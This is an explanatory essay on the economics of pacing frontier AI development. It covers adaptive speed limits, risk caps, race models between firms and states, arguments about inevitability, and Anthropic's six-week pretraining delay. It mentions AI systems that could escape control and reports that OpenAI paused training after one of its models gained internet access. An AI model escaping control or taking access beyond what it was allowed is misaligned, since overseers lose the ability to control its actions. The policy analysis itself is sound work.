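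Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator should set an adaptive speed limit. In each period the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, and forbids the company from going further. For example, if a company sells an AI doctor and the regulator would begin with 50 hospitals, the company may supply up to 50. If the results are good, the regulator might raise the limit to 200 the next year. If they are bad, it would leave the limit at 50. It can't lower the limit, because hospitals in the model can't give the system up.

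Under this rule, society does at least as well as if the regulator had made every decision itself, whatever the company knows or wants. No rule can guarantee more, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. If the company expands to the limit, the outcome is the same as under the regulator's own plan. If it stops at 30 hospitals, it has some reason to expect trouble or wait for news. When a company that likes risk more than society does holds back, society would want it to hold back too. A tax would be less reliable, since a sufficiently optimistic company would pay it and go ahead.

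Among the rules with this guarantee, an adaptive speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to rewrite. That is useful because companies that expect a regulator to back down have little reason to obey.

However, the guarantee depends on the regulator's knowledge. A regulator that wrongly thinks a technology is safe will set a high limit, and a reckless company will use all of it. The theorem also doesn't give the right limit for any real AI system.

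Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems did no significant harm and scaling them up taught people a lot. They wrote this in June 2026, before OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September. An adaptive limit could have allowed most of the scaling since 2023 and become stricter when the bad news came.

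*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments keep their options open without slowing AI development yet. They would avoid overregulating AI in the short term and build up their ability to regulate it competently later. Building that ability seems worthwhile whether or not one favours limits on the pace of development, since a government can't enforce limits on an AI company it can't inspect. But the ability to act later has option value only while acting later would still work. If a system could escape control during development, the government would need to use its new powers before the danger was obvious.

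### Four ways to pace AI companies

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), responded with four options for American regulation:

- **A pause.** Companies use all their computing power to serve customers and none to improve their best models.
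- **Minimum shares.** Companies use at least 70% of their computing power for customers, for example, and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. A company that passed off other research as safety research would have to give the results to its competitors.
- **Older models for research.** Companies may use AI in their own AI research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier, for example.
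- **A cap on risk.** Outside assessors estimate the chance that each company will cause an existential catastrophe, and the company has to keep it below a limit such as 1% a month.

During such a pause, people could continue to learn from existing AI in the way Gans recommends while nobody built anything more capable.

The AI Futures Project likes the cap on risk best in principle, because it rewards companies for actual safety. A company could meet the cap by withdrawing a misaligned model or choosing a safer design, and would have to slow down only if that wasn't enough. But the cap depends on assessors' judgement of risk, which is much harder to check than how a company uses its computers. Companies would press assessors for lenient estimates, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

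A cap of 1% a month is also very high. According to the post, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group's more ambitious international plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### Whether a cap on risk can coexist with a deadline

A government that caps risk will probably want to limit delay as well. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies stopped, China would need about a year to catch up. Gan therefore sets his limit on delay at one year. In his main scenario, a year of safety research before development cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services.

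The risk is 8% if safety research is 69% as productive as Gan assumes, the lowest productivity at which this plan can meet both promises. If research is as productive as he assumes, the same plan leaves a 2% risk. A regulator who was sure of that productivity could instead choose a plan that starts with seven and a half months of safety research. Customers would lose less, 4.1% of five years' services, and the risk would be 8%. If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both promises. Between 57% and 69%, he can neither offer a plan that meets both nor rule one out.

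The 13% loss would feel worse than it sounds, because customers would receive no services for the first 30 months. The average loss is low only because services become so valuable afterwards.

Staying within the cap doesn't ensure that the total risk is low either. Gan caps the risk of catastrophe at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. If all three stayed at the cap for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly more than at full speed. His plan does far better because the monthly risk stays well below the cap for most of that time.

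None of the inputs is a measurement. The AI Futures Project offered its numbers "for the sake of example", including the 75% risk and a guess that a good system of risk assessment would lower it to around 40%. Gan derived the productivity of safety research from these two figures. He treated the system as a one-year pause and calculated that each month of research would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger. If the AI Futures Project had guessed 60% instead of 40%, the same method would make research only about 43% as productive, and no plan could meet both the cap and the deadline. The scenario shows how the cap, the deadline and the research depend on one another, but it is not evidence that a year's delay would make AI safe.

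The timing of the delay also matters. In the scenario, three quarters of the risk comes in the last three of the 18 months, when the models are most capable. A one-year pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Starting the same pause after about month 17 increases the risk, because the company spends a year with a very dangerous model and has little development left for the safety research to make safer.

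It may be worth waiting a while before pausing, since more capable models could help with safety research. Gan finds that this justifies waiting only if early research also goes out of date. If research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what people learn at the start is useless by then, the best time to pause is after about nine months. Even so, the risk of catastrophe is only slightly lower, at 27% instead of 30%.

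### Delay without learning

Sometimes people learn nothing useful while they wait. In the power grid example, a year of useless tests cost $9 billion. A slowdown in AI development could be worse than that, because existing models may be dangerous too.

Suppose a company's models pass through three stages of six months each, with monthly risks of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The total risk is about 31%. At half the speed, each stage lasts a year and the total rises to about 52%, because people are exposed to each model for twice as long. The slower pace also doesn't reduce the risk of moving from one model to the next, since the company still makes the same transitions.

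Gan finds the same effect in his scenario when safety research achieves nothing. Minimum shares that slow development by a year raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making companies use older models for AI research, with a lag long enough to cause the same delay, raises it by 16.8 points. That rule does more harm because it adds most of the extra time near the end.

An early pause can lower the chance of catastrophe even if nobody learns anything during it. While the company waits with a fairly harmless model, its supply of computer chips keeps growing, so it later gets through the dangerous stages faster. A one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, while a pause that starts after about month 13 raises it.

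This is a weak argument for pausing, because it depends on the assumption that a company can rush through the most dangerous stages without making each step riskier. Gan acknowledges that the result could reverse if faster steps are more dangerous. The AI Futures Project shares Bostrom's worry about a burst of development when a pause ends. Gan's main scenario also excludes any danger that arises after AI surpasses the top human experts.

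People can also use a delay to prepare for harms they already know about. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to include such preparation, for example through new laws or vaccines, and assume that harms become harder to repair as a technology spreads. A government that expects to learn nothing new about AI might therefore still want time to secure its power stations. For loss of control, though, most of the benefit of delay has to come from safety research. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that today's models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan takes this as grounds for optimism, but not as a figure a regulator could rely on.

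## Whether competing firms and states adopt at the right speed

Economists who favour adopting new technology usually trust competition to set the pace, because companies lose customers if they adopt too slowly and waste money if they adopt too fast. This works well when companies bear most of the losses from their own mistakes, but a catastrophe caused by AI would harm everybody.

Suppose an AI system would be worth $100 trillion to society if it worked, but would kill all 340 million Americans if it failed. At $10 million per life, that is a loss of $3,400 trillion, not counting the rest of the world. Launching the system is worthwhile on average only if the risk of failure is below about 2.9%. The company that builds it might keep 2% of the gains, as Nordhaus found for past innovations, and so make $2 trillion. It can't lose more than it owns, say $1 trillion, so on average it profits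 from launching at any risk below about 67%. Ignoring 98% of the benefits should make the company too cautious, but it also ignores more than 99.9% of the harm. In ordinary innovation, firms can also do too much research, because some of their profit comes from taking business from rivals, but the only harm is wasted effort.

The company's owners would die in such a catastrophe too, and presumably they want to live. That would restrain them if nobody else could build the system, but much less if they expected a rival to build it anyway.

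### Firms that race at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more resources into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. If the number of firms exceeds a threshold, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

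A simplified race with invented numbers, which are not from the paper, shows how this can happen. Each firm has the same budget, and its chance of winning is its share of all the money spent on speed. The chance that the winner's AGI causes a catastrophe equals the fraction of its budget that the winner spent on speed. A safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, and a catastrophe costs every firm 100. If each firm does what is best for itself given what the others do, the results are:

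| Number of firms | Budget spent on speed (also the risk of catastrophe) | Average result for each firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 20% | +20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 |
| 10 | 31% | −24 |

With five firms, each expects to lose 14. A firm that gave up would expect to lose 29, because it would have no chance of the prize and the other four would still run the same risk. If all five cut their spending on speed to 10%, each would expect to gain 8, but then any one could do better by speeding up again.

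In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda says a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so the firm may as well try to win. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. They may also sincerely want regulation, since rules that bind everyone would let them spend more on safety without falling behind.

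A firm can sometimes help itself by promising to be careful, if its rivals believe the promise. Suppose one firm in the two-firm race commits to spending only 10% of its budget on speed. The other firm's best response is to cut its own share from 20% to about 15%, because it no longer has to hurry as much. The total risk falls from 20% to about 13%, and both firms are better off.

Limiting computer chips and other resources has a less predictable effect. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources make AGI safer if there are few firms, because they can increase both speed and safety, but more dangerous if there are many. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. A cautious public project could also help by encouraging private firms to slow down.

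This is nearly the opposite of Aghion's advice to bring more newcomers into the AI market. Competition is usually good for customers because they can leave a firm that sells a dangerous pump for one that sells a safer pump. In a race to AGI, the catastrophe could happen before customers could switch. But fewer firms would make it harder to displace the winner and would concentrate power, which is what Aghion and Carvalho worry about. A government could perhaps avoid some of this conflict by limiting how many companies train the most capable models while letting many others build products with them.

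The model also assumes that safety always slows a company down, but a company may attract customers or staff by being careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the head of Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". When people choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people tell them this. This is one executive's account of his own company, though firms short of talented researchers would plausibly listen. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

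### Why a country might build a dangerous AI early

Governments may have even stronger reasons to race. Standard finance theory recommends waiting before making an irreversible investment with very uncertain results. Yet the United States and China have been investing faster while acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) tries to explain why.

In the model, two countries can deploy AGI. The leader, which deploys it first, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize V, of which the other country, the follower, receives a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each country D. On average they receive:

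- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same for both, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. The country prefers to lead whenever

(1 − 2S)πV > I

D no longer appears, so making the catastrophe worse doesn't make either country more careful.

Suppose the first country to deploy AGI wins a prize of 100 and the follower gets nothing. Deployment costs 10, the system is safe with 80% probability, and a catastrophe costs each country 1,000. The leader then loses 130 on average and the follower loses 200. Each country would rather lead, though both would be better off if nobody deployed AGI. A country without a rival would deploy it only for a prize above about 263, but a country that expects its rival to deploy if it doesn't will do so for any prize above 12.5. Tan calls the range between these two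 values the "suicide region".

Fear of nuclear war deters countries better than fear of an AI catastrophe, because a country that does not attack usually survives. A more destructive nuclear war therefore makes a first strike less attractive. A worse AI catastrophe would hurt those behind in the race as much as the leader, so staying behind would not protect them.

Distrust strengthens the incentive to race. If a country thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's has only a 70% chance, it expects to lose 300 by following and 130 by leading. The advantage of leading grows from 70 to 170, and would be larger if the catastrophe were worse. So the people who most fear a catastrophe could be in the greatest hurry to build AGI. Tan thinks this describes several heads of AI companies, including Amodei, though he denies that Anthropic's strategy is to build safe AI before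 others build unsafe AI.

A limited disaster might not stop the race either. It could raise governments' estimate of D, but D doesn't affect this comparison. It could also convince them that AGI is less likely to be safe, which would reduce the value of winning, but the effect is small. If their estimate of π, the probability that AGI is safe, fell from 80% to 40%, the smallest prize worth racing for would rise only from 12.5 to 25.

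Tan wants to change what each side can win or lose. One way is to make the leader pay for a catastrophe, for example by depositing money beforehand. The paper's formula for the necessary payment gives zero when the winner takes everything, which can't be right. By the model's own thresholds, the leader would have to face a private penalty as large as D, and no deposit could cover human extinction. Another way is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower about 49% of it would close the suicide region. But the follower would need to trust that promise, and might be unable to enforce it against a country with superintelligence.

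O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, blame the economy's pursuit of endless growth and want to replace it with other goals. That might weaken the commercial race, but governments could still race for military power even if they cared nothing about GDP.

### When both sides would rather stop

Tan compares leading only with following, which assumes that somebody will deploy AGI. If a country in the example expected its rival to hold back, it would lose 130 by deploying AGI and nothing by holding back too. With these numbers, which Tan calls suicidal, an agreement to wait would be stable as long as each country trusted the other.

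A philosophy teacher makes a similar argument in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building, regardless of what the other does, so both have a reason to break an agreement to hold back. In a "stag hunt", each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and builds only if it expects the other to build.

Suppose winning the race is worth 100, losing it is worth −100 and a catastrophe is worth −900 to each side. If both build, each has an equal chance of winning. The table shows what one country can expect.

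| What happens | Risk of catastrophe 5% | Risk of catastrophe 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only this country builds | +50 | −100 |
| Only the rival builds | −140 | −260 |
| Both build | −45 | −180 |

At a 5% risk, a country gains by building alone, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, it loses by building alone, so the race is a stag hunt. The race changes from one to the other when the risk reaches

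W / (W + D)

where W is the value of winning and D is the cost of a catastrophe. Here the threshold is 100/1,000, or 10%. Hunter Ash, whom the essay criticises, thinks deterrence fails unless the risk is well above 50%. That would be true only if winning were worth more than a catastrophe would cost.

Countries in a stag hunt can still end up racing each other. Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024, because a country could break out of it too easily and a few months' lead might be decisive. If the risk is above the threshold, neither country wants to break out, but each may fear that the other has done so. They would therefore need reliable inspections more than punishments.

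Both sides would also have to believe that the risk is above the threshold. If American leaders put the risk at 20% and Chinese leaders put it at 2%, China would gain by building alone and the agreement would fail. One commenter pointed out that a leader who expected superintelligence to prevent his own death from old age might also value winning much more than these numbers imply. The essay therefore shows that an agreement is possible under some plausible beliefs, and that persuading the other side of the danger can matter as much as inspecting its data centres.

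### Is resistance futile?

Mechanize, the startup that Barnett co-founded, made a broader argument against restraint in its 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written*. Mechanize argues that people can delay technological development but not stop it. It says that inventions appear soon after people have what they need to make them, and that separate civilisations often invent the same things. For example, when the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found irrigation, currency and a professional army. Mechanize also argues that countries could restrict nuclear power because they had other sources of energy, but that many built nuclear weapons because those had no substitute. It concludes that AI able to replace workers entirely is inevitable too, and that people can choose only whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

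In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that people have more influence over which technologies they develop. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draft animals, but Drago answers that people could have pushed carts by hand. Solar and wind power became cheap partly because governments and investors supported them before they were profitable. Choices that were not the most profitable at the time also contributed a lot to AI, such as Google's decision to publish the research behind today's language models. Drago wants talented researchers to build AI that makes workers more useful. His company develops such AI, so he has a commercial interest in this view, as Mechanize does in automation.

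Drago shows that people can change the order in which technologies arrive, but his examples are less useful against the claim that nobody gives up a technology with a decisive advantage. Solar power succeeded by replacing coal, and people who want to avoid superintelligence may have no equally powerful substitute. But the history of nuclear weapons doesn't fully support Mechanize. Only nine countries have them, although many more could have built them, so treaties, alliances and fear have had some effect even on a technology with no substitute.

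Mechanize's evidence is also compatible with a two-year pause, since its essay says the computing power needed to train GPT-4 became available around 2020 and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. Kulveit adds that humanity coordinates poorly today but could become better at choosing which technologies to develop.

*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by someone who agrees that technology largely determines how societies develop, argues that how a change happens matters even when the change is inevitable. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while millions of people had to flee their homes when India became independent. The essay acknowledges that delay has victims too, such as people who die in accidents that self-driving cars would have prevented. Mechanize would therefore need to show that faster is better, and arguing that AI will come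 eventually doesn't show that.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous amount of data before further training shapes its behaviour. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related projects.

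Amodei considers Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining very substantial. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he notes that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than 6–12 months. But the AI Futures Project estimates that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff and existing models can keep finding better methods, which Anthropic can use when it starts training the next model.

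The estimate doesn't measure everything the delay might achieve. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect the model from theft or to find a serious flaw in its training, the benefit could be large even though dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time.

Anthropic is also trying out a rule that would slow the research itself, under which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants a law that requires all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days. If companies followed the 14-day rule the whole time AI was taking over AI research, Lifland expects it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He expects the 60–90 day rule would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5–5 months.

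*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. While they wait, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimates are not independent confirmation. Both delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), said could greatly reduce the risk.

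Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the news, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, so investors did not punish the company for its caution. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially since the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before. Investors may also have liked the prospect of rules that would slow Anthropic's competitors.

### From one company to an agreement

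A company that slows down alone can't delay by more than its lead unless it is willing to fall behind. A law covering American companies could allow a longer delay, up to their lead over China. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter by AI company employees, describes this pressure on both companies and countries.

Companies can't easily arrange a slowdown among themselves. Competition law usually stops rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei within a day of his September essay. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had opposed the idea, and the American and Chinese governments did not join in. OpenAI paused some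 training later that month, but it did so because one of its models had gained internet access.

A company can easily say it agrees to slow down, so its rivals have no reason to do the same unless they believe it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies need "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of occasional decisions to slow down. Anthropic has taken a step towards this by giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. This lets governments find out whether such inspections work before requiring them of every company, although it doesn't show what Anthropic's rivals are doing.

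Amodei and Lifland disagree most about China. Amodei thinks pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. He favours international coordination and continued limits on chip exports. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

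Lifland's plan could lose part of that lead if the talks fail, while Amodei's could lead to superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. Which plan is better depends on how long alignment will take and on what Chinese leaders believe about the danger. Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech, and the United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A treaty would need much more than this, but it gives both governments some reason to test whether the other would accept inspections.
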